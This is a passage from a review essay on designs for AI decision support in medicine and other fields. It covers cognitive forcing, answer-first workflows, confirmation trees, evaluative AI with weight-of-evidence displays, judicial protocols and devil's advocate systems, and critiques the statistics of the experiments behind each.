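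Buçinca and colleagues also examined whether the benefit depended on "need for cognition", a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. They measured it with four questions and split the participants at the median. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely right answers from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoyed thinking more. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers worry that forcing could therefore widen gaps between people. But when only the ingredient had to be right, the two halves gained almost equally, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The researchers also tested each half separately, and a significant result in one half but not the other is weak evidence that the halves differ. The people who enjoyed thinking more benefited most from the forcing designs, but trusted and liked them significantly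 less than the other designs. The remaining participants rated both kinds about the same.

### Leaving part of the explanation out

A gentler way to provoke thought is to show the recommendation straight away but explain only part of it, so the user has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two studies. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose links had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

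Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about ease of checking may explain this. When an explanation lays out a route with its lengths, adding them up is easy, and leaving out a piece only makes the check harder. If so, forcing is worth trying mainly where a complete explanation would not make the answer easy to check. The result is evidence against the idea that effort is valuable in itself, at least on tasks like these.

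### Advice on request and advice after disagreement

Buçinca's simulated AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) used a real face-recognition model that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, as an officer does when checking a passport. With a model this accurate, overall accuracy improves only if overreliance falls by more than 12 points for each point that underreliance rises.

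In the first of three experiments, 80 people saw the model's verdict automatically on half of the pairs and only on request on the other half. They asked for it 26.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was about the same either way. With advice on request, they did slightly worse when the model was right and somewhat better when it was wrong, though the improvement was not significant. They also followed advice more readily when they had requested it than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. A request button therefore does little to prevent overreliance when people have no opinion of their own to compare with the system's.

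A second experiment, with 77 people, always showed the verdict but showed a similarity score only when participants pressed the button. They asked for the score on 12.6% of pairs. On those pairs, they agreed with the verdict less often than when the score appeared automatically, and they made more mistakes when the verdict was right. They seem to have asked because they already doubted the verdict, and the score did not reassure them. Someone in the hospital who doubts the system might not be reassured by a probability alone either.

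The last experiment resembles what many hospitals might want. Eighty-six people judged each pair alone, and the model's verdict appeared only if it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues broke the errors down as shares of all pairs:

| | Verdict shown at once | Verdict shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
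| Made the same mistake as the model and saw nothing | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The difference in overall accuracy was not significant. People clung to their first answers to some extent, but far from always. When a wrong verdict contradicted a right first answer, they kept their answer 84% of the time (the RSR). When a right verdict contradicted a wrong first answer, they switched 59% of the time (the RAIR). They were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice.

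Kokje and colleagues summarize their results as less overreliance in exchange for more underreliance. For this last experiment, that summary is hard to reconcile with their own table of decisions, in which both kinds of active error fell. People agreed less often with the advice they saw, but the comparison is uneven because they saw advice only when they had already disagreed with it. The design's real drawback is that it showed no advice when the person and the model made the same mistake, which happened on about a quarter of the pairs that the model got wrong. As a result, final answers matched a wrong prediction more often with this design (2.82% of pairs) than when the verdict always appeared (2.12%).

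### Warnings

A written warning that the system may be wrong is simpler to add than any of these designs, and it lets the user carry on. The 2021 experiment included such a warning, a message about low confidence, and participants who saw it did not differ significantly from those who saw the explanation alone.

Kokje and colleagues describe two earlier face-matching experiments that give some idea of what general messages can do. In the first, by Fysh and Bindemann (2018), the system's judgements still influenced participants who had been told to ignore them. In the second, from 2024, Kokje's own team varied what they told participants about the system's accuracy while keeping its real accuracy the same. Participants followed the system more when they believed it was highly accurate and less when they believed it was not.

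A warning can therefore change how often people accept a system's recommendations, but these results don't suggest that it helps them identify the wrong ones. A general notice that "this system makes mistakes" gives no information about whether a particular answer is right.

### Which opinion should come first in medicine

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) is the closest clinical test of whether it matters if physicians judge a case before or after seeing the system's answer. In this randomized trial, published in a journal in 2026, seventy American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases based on real patients in an hour. The researchers instructed GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to give its own analysis, compare it with the physician's, and comment on where they differed.

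Twenty-seven physicians saw the system's answer before writing their own. The other 43 first wrote an answer using ordinary references, pasted it into the system along with the case, read the system's answer, and then kept or revised their own. Two graders, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

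| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references only | 75% |
| System's opinion second | 82% |
| System's opinion first | 85% |
| System alone | 87% |

Both orders helped. Physicians who saw the system's answer first scored three points higher than those who answered first, but the difference was not significant. Its confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of answering first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the system first. The trial was designed to detect a ten-point difference, so it cannot rule out a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the system first scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 16.

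This is evidence against requiring physicians to answer first, but the trial did not isolate the effect of order, because the comparison of the two opinions appeared automatically for physicians who had answered first and was optional for the rest. Everett and colleagues also describe the trial as exploratory, and they did not report separately on cases where the system was wrong, which is where answering first ought to help. The system scored 87% on its own, so physicians had more to gain from using its advice than from resisting it.

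Among the physicians who answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they read the system's opinion and fell in 12. Answering first added about a minute per case, or a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. That is not long for a difficult diagnosis, but it would add up over a shift.

The trial's most useful finding for designers is that the physician's answer influenced the system's. In a sample of 58 cases, the system's list included all three of her diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received her answer beforehand, and only 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard her answer. Having the physician answer first protects her from the system's influence, but a system that repeats her diagnoses is of little use as a second opinion.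 The obvious fix is to let her answer first but withhold her answer from the model until it has finished its own analysis.

*Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, also found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first. It pooled 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. But Buçinca and colleagues cite an earlier experiment outside medicine in which people made better decisions when they first answered without help. The best order probably depends on how much better the system is than the person, and on what share of its errors the person would have caught alone.

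### Keeping the two judgements apart

If people resist good advice once they have answered, one solution is not to give them any. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, study a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the system's answer.
2. The system judges it without seeing the person's.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
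4. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without the system's advice, breaks the tie.

This procedure doesn't require anyone to decide how much to trust the system. When there are two possible answers, it is a majority vote among two people and the system, in which the second person votes only if the first person and the system disagree.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, to calculate what the tree would have decided for every possible pair of people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, finding lesions during colonoscopy, spotting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points (4.45 on average). In 16 further comparisons, the AI's advice came with an explanation. The tree was clearly better in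 11 of these, about equal in two and worse in three.

The explanation lies in how the two procedures settle disagreements. When the AI was right and a person had first thought otherwise, she adopted its advice only 34% of the time. A second person working alone reached the AI's right answer 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, she stuck to her answer 80% of the time, while the second person sided with her only 47% of the time. Applied to 1,000 typical cases, those rates give:

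| Disagreements | Settled correctly with advice | Settled correctly by a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 210 where the AI is right | 71 | 149 |
| 130 where the AI is wrong | 104 | 61 |
| All 340 | 175 | 210 |

The second person adds 35 right decisions per 1,000, roughly in line with the measured gain. Almost all the benefit comes from reducing underreliance. Overreliance gets worse. When the AI was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than advice-taking and 17.2 points less accurate than people with no AI. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right on 77% of the cases. Most challenge designs aim to reduce overreliance, but underreliance also causes errors that can be fixed.

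The algebra makes the comparison precise. Let p be a person's chance of being right alone and s the system's. If there are two options, errors are independent, and nobody abandons an answer that the system shares, then

accuracy with advice = ps + p(1 − s) × RSR + (1 − p)s × RAIR

accuracy of the tree = ps + p(1 − s) × p + (1 − p)s × p.

The only change is that p replaces both reliance measures. Advice-taking depends on how well people can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones, whereas the tree depends on how well a fresh person can do the task, so it fails where people are bad at the task. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and the AI scored 87%, and the formula puts the tree's score at about 70%. Explained advice beat the tree three times, all on that dataset.

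Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the physician is right about 85 patients in 100 and the system about 90. If their errors are independent, the tree would be right about 95 patients and would need a second physician for 22. If instead the physician is wrong about every patient the system gets wrong, the two agree on a wrong answer for ten patients, and the tree cannot do better than 90. Real errors seem to overlap a good deal. The tie-breaker sides with a correct colleague only 47% of the time, less often than chance, which suggests that the cases the AI gets wrong are hard for people too.

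The tree takes up a second person's time. Across the ten datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed a tie-breaker, so 100 cases would take between 122 and 149 human judgements instead of 100. This extra labour may explain part of the tree's advantage over a single advised person. Berger, Analytis and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for the contested cases. With a weak first judge and a strong tie-breaker, the tree did 17 points better than giving the weak judge advice. With a weak tie-breaker, it did between 1 and 3.3 points worse than advice-taking, depending on the first judge.

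A hospital could organize this more easily for reading scans than for emergencies, where a second physician may be busy with another patient. Tie-breakers in a hospital would also know that a case was contested, unlike the people in the datasets, and that might change how they judge it. If the first physician and the system made the same mistake, no second physician would be called, because there would be no disagreement to settle.

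## Showing evidence for and against each option instead of a verdict

Cognitive forcing only delays the system's verdict. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes leaving it out. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are considering, gives you the evidence for and against it, does the same for any alternative you raise, and rarely offers an opinion. Most decision support behaves like Bluster, and Miller thinks cognitive forcing does too.

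He calls Prudence's approach "evaluative AI". It is the evaluative support described in earlier sections. He sketches an interface for diagnosing seven kinds of skin lesion. The system highlights the three most likely, and the dermatologist picks one to examine. If she picks basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, she sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding count in favour of it, while its asymmetry, itching and recent change of colour count against it. She can then examine the other two.

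Miller intends this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, made by someone who is accountable for them and has time to explore. In the case of the man with chest pain, the stakes are high enough, but there may not be enough time.

### Miller's three premises

Miller's first premise is that recommendations take control away from the person. A system that recommends "embolism" has already chosen which diagnosis the physician considers. If she rejects that diagnosis, she gets no help with the alternatives. Even an explanation of why the answer is embolism rather than dissection only supports embolism and leaves out the evidence for dissection.

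As evidence that people want more control, Miller reports that only three of more than 100 people at one of his talks chose Bluster, but this is weak evidence about clinicians at work. Clinicians in interviews were more divided. An intensive-care doctor quoted in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action" and preferred to see the data and decide. But some participants in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of time-critical medical events, found risk levels hard to interpret and wanted the system to tell them plainly what it advised. They also worried about their legal position if they disagreed with a recommendation and it stayed in the patient's record. Evaluative support would ease that worry, though a stored list of evidence against a physician's choice could also be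 awkward for her.

Control also has a drawback that Miller says little about. Someone who decides which options to examine can leave out the right one. A physician who is sure of embolism may never ask about dissection, and she will discover the difference in blood pressure between the patient's arms only if she asks what counts against embolism.

The second premise is that recommendations don't fit the way people reason. Miller draws on the philosopher Charles Peirce's account of abductive reasoning, in which a person notices something surprising, thinks of possible causes, judges how plausible each is, settles on one and revises it if new evidence appears. A physician, for example, is trying to explain a patient's chest pain. If a system gives her the answer "embolism", she also has to explain why it gave that answer, and the usual explanations help only with this second task.

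Some of Miller's evidence for this premise favours a different design. In a study he cites of trainee anaesthetists (Rudolph, 2003), those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This result supports showing people the evidence against their own answer, as critiquing systems also do, at least as strongly as it supports giving them a balanced list for every option.

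Clinicians agree that decision support should fit their reasoning, but what fits depends on the case. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that clinicians valued AI in straightforward decisions only when it reinforced the guidelines they already trusted. They saw more use for it with unusual patients, but doubted it could capture those patients' complexity.

The design doesn't guarantee the third premise, which is that balanced evidence would reduce both overreliance and underreliance because there is no recommendation to follow blindly or reject unfairly. A person can copy the option with the longest list of supporting evidence as thoughtlessly as she can copy a verdict, and if the model is wrong, its evidence will usually favor the wrong option. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that his design probably demands more mental effort.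 He expects people to engage with the evidence because they control the process and it feels natural, but experiments need to test whether they do.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

A system that gives evidence for and against a diagnosis needs a way of deciding which side each finding belongs on. The method that Miller's colleagues chose is called weight of evidence. For a finding e and a hypothesis h,

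weight = log [ P(e | h) ÷ P(e | not h) ].

The numerator is how often the finding occurs when the hypothesis is true, and the denominator is how often it occurs when the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero means the finding is equally common either way.

Take an invented skin lesion with two findings, and natural logarithms:

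| | Share of malignant lesions with it | Share of benign lesions with it | Weight for "malignant" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding A | 60% | 20% | log 3 = +1.10 |
| Finding B | 10% | 40% | log 0.25 = −1.39 |
| Both | | | −0.29 |

The weights can be added because multiplying ratios is the same as adding their logarithms. A total of −0.29 means the two findings together multiply the odds of malignancy by 0.75. If 20% of the lesions a clinic sees are malignant, the odds before the findings are 1 to 4, and the findings reduce the chance of malignancy from 20% to about 16%.

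A recommendation of "benign" would hide that one finding points strongly towards cancer. When the screen shows both weights, the dermatologist can apply her own knowledge. If she thinks that finding B is an effect of the lighting, she can disregard it, and the chance of cancer rises to 43%. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) add this kind of judgement to the formula by multiplying each weight by a number for its importance. Their example is dense hair in a photograph of a lesion, which may carry a high weight in the model but is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a clinician would set its importance to zero. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that applies the method to images of skin lesions.

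Adding the weights is correct only if the findings are independent among malignant lesions and among benign ones, meaning that within each group, having one finding makes the other neither more nor less likely. Real findings often aren't independent in this way. Suppose that an irregular border and an asymmetric shape always occur together, and that each appears in 60% of malignant lesions and 20% of benign ones. Together they amount to one piece of evidence, which should raise the chance of cancer from 20% to 43%. A system that adds both weights will put it at 69%. The man with chest pain has a racing heart and is short of breath. Those symptoms tend to go together, so adding their weights would overstate the case for embolism.

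The weights also leave out how common each disease is. In a clinic where only 2% of lesions are malignant, the same two findings leave about a 1.5% chance of malignancy, although the screen shows identical evidence. Because aortic dissection is rare, a physician who sees strong evidence for it still has to take its rarity into account, either from memory or with a reminder from the system.

### When people saw the evidence for every option

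Le and colleagues tested the method on house prices in Ames, Iowa. They asked 302 people, recruited online, to judge whether each of 12 houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weights behind it. Another saw those weights but wasn't told which price they referred to. A third, the evaluative group, saw the weights for all three prices but no prediction.

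| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Minutes for the whole task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Compared with an explained recommendation, evaluative support cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 points and raised disagreement with right ones by about seven. It therefore reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, whereas Miller had hoped it would reduce both. It took no more time, but Le and colleagues had expected it to take less.

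The comparison with the middle group is more favourable. People who saw the evidence for all three prices agreed with wrong predictions about as often as the middle group did, but were much more likely to agree with right ones. Seeing the evidence for the other prices apparently helped them recognize when the model's prediction was well supported.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence in an answer and 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The evaluative group scored significantly better than the group with recommendations (p = 0.016) and the group with the hidden prediction (p = 0.003). But under this formula, someone who stated 50% confidence in every answer would score 0.25, which is better than all three groups' averages.

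The study's design limits what can be concluded from the reliance figures. The researchers chose houses so that the model was wrong about six of the 12. As in other laboratory experiments, this favours designs that make people disagree with the model. There was also no group without AI. In two of the groups, "reliance" means agreement with a prediction that people never saw, so some of it must be coincidence.

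Another 95 people did the same task and explained each choice in writing. Those shown evidence for every price referred to it more often than the other groups, and several noticed when two prices had equally good support. But for one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". All the participants chose "medium", but the house had sold for a high price. Le and colleagues call this deceptive evidence. This result is a serious problem for the third premise, because withholding the verdict did not protect people from the model's mistake.

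### An experiment that found no benefit

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, came closer to Miller's proposal by showing evidence only when people asked for it. His 375 participants in Germany saw 20 characteristics of each of four real people, such as age, education and whether they worked part-time, and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. He paid participants £3 plus up to £6 for accuracy, intending to imitate high stakes. He drew the cases from a pool of 20 people, 15 of whom the model classified correctly. He took the model's evidence from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output into contributions from each input, and displayed it as bar charts and text.

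| | People | Brier score | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only, always visible | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence behind two buttons (evaluative) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that the evaluative group would make the best estimates, but it had the worst average score, though the differences between the groups were not significant (p = 0.154). The sample was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so the study could have missed a small benefit, although the averages don't suggest one. Participants who saw the evidence on the screen or could reveal it with buttons took significantly longer than those with no AI or only a recommendation, but did not report significantly more mental effort.

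This result is usually explained by low engagement, and Kornowicz himself describes engagement as limited, but the clicks suggest it was not that low. Of the 91 people in the evaluative group, 57 (63%) opened the evidence for and against in every round, and the rest skipped some or all of it. Most people opened both sides within seconds of each other, so they were probably not testing a hypothesis step by step in the way Miller imagined.

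What participants wrote afterwards casts more doubt on the second premise. Among those without AI, 92% mentioned at least one characteristic of the people they had judged, with an average of 3.1. In the evaluative group, 55% did, with an average of 1.6, and the other AI groups were similar to the evaluative group. Kornowicz suspects that people left part of the thinking to the system, even when it gave no answer. It's also possible that people with AI had something else to write about.

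### Why the two experiments disagree

The accuracy of the two models accounts for much of the difference. Le's model was right on half of the cases, and Kornowicz's on about three-quarters. On Le's task, evaluative support reduced agreement with wrong predictions by 20.6 points and increased disagreement with right ones by 6.6 points. If it had had the same effects on Kornowicz's task, with two options and a model that is right 75% of the time, accuracy would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points (0.25 × 20.6 − 0.75 × 6.6), which is too little for an experiment of this size to detect. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither is a reason to expect much from evaluative support when the underlying system is good.

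The number of options also matters. Le's participants chose among three prices, so the list of evidence for each price gave them different information. Kornowicz's task had only two answers, and any evidence for a high income was equally evidence against a low one. Anyone who compared the two bar charts could work out the model's prediction, so the evidence amounted to an unstated recommendation with an explanation. Differential diagnosis is more like Le's task, because a physician weighs many diseases that share symptoms.

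The buttons may also have hurt performance. People who saw the same evidence without having to click for it scored 0.185, against 0.230 for those who had to click. The difference could be due to chance, but this comparison is the only direct test of Miller's claim that control over the evidence helps, and its result goes against the claim. The effects of other differences between the studies are harder to judge. Kornowicz's participants had 20 facts to consider instead of six, and only four cases to get used to the system. He had also added text because a pretest showed that people did not understand bar charts like those Le used. He points out that 44% of the people without AI did better than his model, so there was less to gain from using it.

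Both experiments used lay people, whereas Miller's argument is about experts. A dermatologist can tell that hair in a skin image is irrelevant to the diagnosis, but someone recruited online to value houses in Iowa has little basis for overruling the weight a system gives to a piece of evidence.

### Similar cases for each diagnosis

Federico Cabitza's group at the University of Milano-Bicocca has tested related designs on doctors. In *Never tell me the odds* (Cabitza, Natali and colleagues, 2024), 16 orthopaedists looked for fractures in 18 X-rays of the spine. Each doctor gave a diagnosis and then saw three similar X-rays from earlier patients whose diagnosis was known. Two matched the doctor's answer and one had the opposite diagnosis. The doctor could then revise the answer. The design was meant to explain each possible outcome through an example and leave the comparison to the doctor.

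Accuracy over the 288 decisions rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not a significant change (p = 0.53). The doctors changed their minds only 16 times, correcting 11 wrong answers and abandoning five right ones. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 21% of the time. Cabitza and colleagues calculate that the design prevents one error in roughly every 50 decisions, and that it would take 6,000 decisions to show that an effect this small is real. The doctors' confidence did rise significantly more often than it fell, although most of their answers stayed the same.

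The doctors may have changed so little for two reasons. The display was unbalanced, because two of the three examples supported the answer the doctor had already given. Similar-looking X-rays can also mislead. For one fracture that is hard to see on plain film, the system's closest matches were healthy spines.

Six of the ten specialists became more accurate with the system, but none of the six residents did, even though the residents found it more useful. The residents had started out more accurate (83% against 76%), which left them less room to improve. These results contradict one of the paper's recommendations, that similar cases may help less experienced readers more.

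### The judicial protocol

The group's next design gives the doctor an explanation supporting each answer. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, call it judicial because the doctor judges between the competing explanations. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists examined 18 difficult X-rays, first unaided and then with two coloured overlays called activation maps. One map marked the areas of the image that favoured a fracture, and the other marked those that favoured no fracture.

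Experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, and Cabitza and colleagues suspect that comparing two explanations overloaded them. This fits the earlier experiment, in which only specialists improved. It also makes sense for any design that leaves the final decision to the user, because a doctor choosing between two highlighted areas has to know what a fracture looks like in each. But the same group ran both experiments, each with 16 participants, so the agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

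A p-value of 0.045 is weak evidence. If the maps made no difference, a result at least this strong would still occur 4.5% of the time. If the true effect were as large as the one observed, a repeat study with the same sample size would have only about a 52% chance of reaching significance. The result also covers only one of the four combinations of doctor experience and X-ray difficulty. If the maps had no effect in any of them, four independent tests would have about a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05.

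The published figures for the effect are also hard to reconcile. Fregosi, in *How to Explain in XAI?*, gives the improvement among experienced clinicians as 0.99 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.47 and the same p-value of 0.045. An interval that far from zero would normally come with a p-value below 0.001. On the experiment's main question, she reports that accuracy across all the doctors was no worse with the maps than without them.

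The experiment compared each doctor's answers before and after seeing the maps, so some doctors might have corrected their answers simply by looking at the X-ray again. No group received an ordinary recommendation, so a hospital can't use the result to decide which of the two to buy. Fregosi expects the recommendation to lead to greater accuracy, because a single confident answer leaves less room for doubt. Her case for the judicial protocol rests more on doctors' confidence and their sense that the decision is their own.

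In *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, a further study that makes the missing comparison, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza describe two versions of the protocol. In the Alternative version, one system presents two diagnoses and justifies both. In the Antagonist version, two systems each argue for a different diagnosis, which is close to debate. The content can be the same, but the framing may affect how people take it. Fregosi expects a single system that argues both sides to look confused, whereas two systems that disagree might look like two specialists with different opinions. The explanations are meant to persuade and need not be factually correct. In *A Frictional Design Approach*, an earlier plan to test the protocol on hate speech, Fregosi and Cabitza warn that the more convincing of two explanations may be the wrong one.

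Medical students and clinicians in the study diagnose ten written cases, five with an ordinary recommendation and then five with one of the judicial versions. Fregosi and colleagues were still collecting data when they described the study in 2025. They acknowledge that practice and tiredness could affect the comparison because every participant gets the ordinary recommendations first. In the judicial cases, a clinician on the team also helped to choose the two diagnoses, one of which is always right. A hospital's system would have to choose the diagnoses itself, and both could be wrong. If it presented persuasive arguments for embolism and pneumonia, the physician could weigh them perfectly and still miss the torn aorta.

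## Arguing against the answer a person or group has given

Unlike evaluative support, which covers every diagnosis, a devil's advocate presents arguments against only the one the physician has already chosen, even when she is right. The name comes from a Catholic Church official who had to argue against making a candidate a saint. If the physician had correctly entered "dissection" for the man with chest pain, the software might display a message that dissection is rare and that his long flight fits well with a blood clot.

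### Assigned and sincere opponents

People's objections, like a system's, can be sincere or assigned. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) cites research on groups by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), who found that dissent is most powerful when the dissenters believe what they argue, and that this effect is hard to reproduce through role-playing.

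One likely reason is that people argue badly for things they don't believe. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, describe the resulting counterarguments as less persuasive or superficial. Listeners also know that a devil's advocate would object to any answer, so the objection itself gives them no reason to think this one is wrong. People who play the role can also feel less accepted by the group, and the others may come to dislike them.

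A language model could solve some of these problems, because it can write a fluent case for almost any position and has no standing in the group to lose. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, however, the instructions told the model which position to attack, so their suggestion that it can present "genuine opposing viewpoints" seems too generous. Its arguments may be better than those of a reluctant colleague, but, like the colleague, it was assigned to disagree.

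### The management experiments

Management researchers tested assigned opposition long before anyone built it into software. *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan, 1986) compared three ways for a group to reach a decision. In devil's advocacy, half of the group proposes a plan and the other half attacks it until they can agree on a revision. In dialectical inquiry, the critics also have to build a rival plan on opposing assumptions. In the consensus approach, everyone discusses the problem until they agree. Both forms of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

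Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain the difference. Groups that used conflict made significantly better recommendations than their members did on average, so they seem to have made good use of what each member knew. This is a modest standard, since a group can beat its average member and still do worse than its best one.

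Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize earlier research as showing that both techniques improve on expert-based approaches that lack conflict. Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis supported devil's advocacy more clearly than dialectical inquiry.

These results are encouraging, but they compare conflict with an open discussion or an unchallenged plan. None of the groups could consult a system that was right 90% of the time. The human critics also had more information than most software has, because they heard both the plan and the assumptions behind it.

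### One advocate against one person

*Beyond Recommender* compares a devil's advocate directly with a recommendation and with evaluative support. Its 140 participants, recruited online, sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. In a pilot, people had got about 80% right without help. The researchers trained two models, one right on 90% of the items and one on 65%, and told participants how accurate theirs was. Everyone answered first, then saw the system's support and gave a final answer. All three designs therefore included a form of cognitive forcing and differed only in what the participant saw next:

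- Recommendation: the model's category, with the words that counted for and against it highlighted.
- Evaluative support (the paper's "Analyzer"): the words for and against every category, with the two likeliest categories marked.
- Devil's advocate: only the words that counted against the participant's own answer, with one other category marked as worth exploring. This appeared even when the model agreed with the participant.

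| | System right 90% of the time | System right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Recommendation beat both other designs | Evaluative support beat the devil's advocate |
| Overreliance | Lower with the devil's advocate than with evaluative support | Lower with the devil's advocate and with evaluative support than with a recommendation |
| Underreliance | Lower with a recommendation than with either other design | Higher with the devil's advocate |

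People using the accurate system did best when they just saw its recommendation, as expected from the break-even condition. With the weak system, average accuracy was highest with evaluative support, but only its lead over the devil's advocate was significant.

Much of the devil's advocate's trouble came from objecting mostly to right answers. Someone who is right 80% of the time starts with about 16 right answers out of 20, so the devil's advocate objected to those as well as the four or so wrong ones. Each time, it also pointed to a different category, which had to be wrong if the participant's first answer was right.

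The paper concludes that the devil's advocate consistently reduces overreliance, which is more than its tests support. With the accurate system, the paper reports only one significant difference in overreliance, between the devil's advocate and evaluative support. That system was wrong on only two of the 20 news items, so every figure for overreliance on it depends on how people responded to those two. The groups were also small, with slightly more than 20 people in each of the six.

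As in the house-price experiment, "underreliance" here partly refers to advice that people never saw. The researchers counted users of the devil's advocate as underreliant whenever their final answer was wrong on an item the model had got right, including when the advocate's objections may have caused the error.

The devil's advocate had its most favourable result on items that both the person and the system had got wrong at first. On these items, the devil's advocate and evaluative support both did better than the weak system's recommendation. This is the benefit one would hope for from a system that objects even when it agrees with the person. However, splitting the answers by who had been right at first left so few in each category that the researchers ran no statistical tests on the split.

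Participants were reluctant to keep working with the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy. With the accurate system, they also found the devil's advocate more complex and more mentally demanding than evaluative support. The researchers suggest, but did not test, a system that gives a recommendation when its confidence is high and an analysis of the options when its confidence is low.

### An advocate in a group discussion

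Chiang and colleagues tested a devil's advocate in group decisions. Their 350 participants formed 120 groups of two or three and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each member first made a private prediction from eight facts about the defendant, such as age, race and criminal record. Members then saw the prediction of a model called RiskComp, discussed the case in a chat and gave their final answers. The majority answer became the group's decision.

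The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a weakness by leaving Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences out of its training data. It was right on only 48% of such cases, compared with 66% overall. It did worse on the cases the groups saw, where it was right on 37.5% of the excluded type and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% of the eight cases in an average session. It had been right on six of the eight practice cases, where participants learned the true outcome, so the groups had reason to trust it more than its accuracy warranted.

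GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, played the devil's advocate in four versions. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion. In the opening version, it posted three short critical questions at the start of the discussion and nothing afterward. In the live version, whenever a member argued for the position it opposed, it questioned the reasoning in a sentence or two.

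Only the live advocate that argued against RiskComp significantly improved accuracy over groups with no advocate (p = 0.047). The gain was 0.135 standard deviations, which for yes-or-no predictions is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half a case out of eight. Since the researchers compared four advocates with the same control group, one p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence.

How the advocate helped is also unclear. None of the four versions significantly changed how often groups followed wrong recommendations. The gain came mainly from cases like those in RiskComp's training data. On the unfamiliar cases, where RiskComp was most often wrong, the advocate did not reliably reduce overreliance. Its instructions did not mention the gap in the training data, so it had no basis for challenging those predictions more strongly than others. Chiang and colleagues suggest including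 that information in the instructions.

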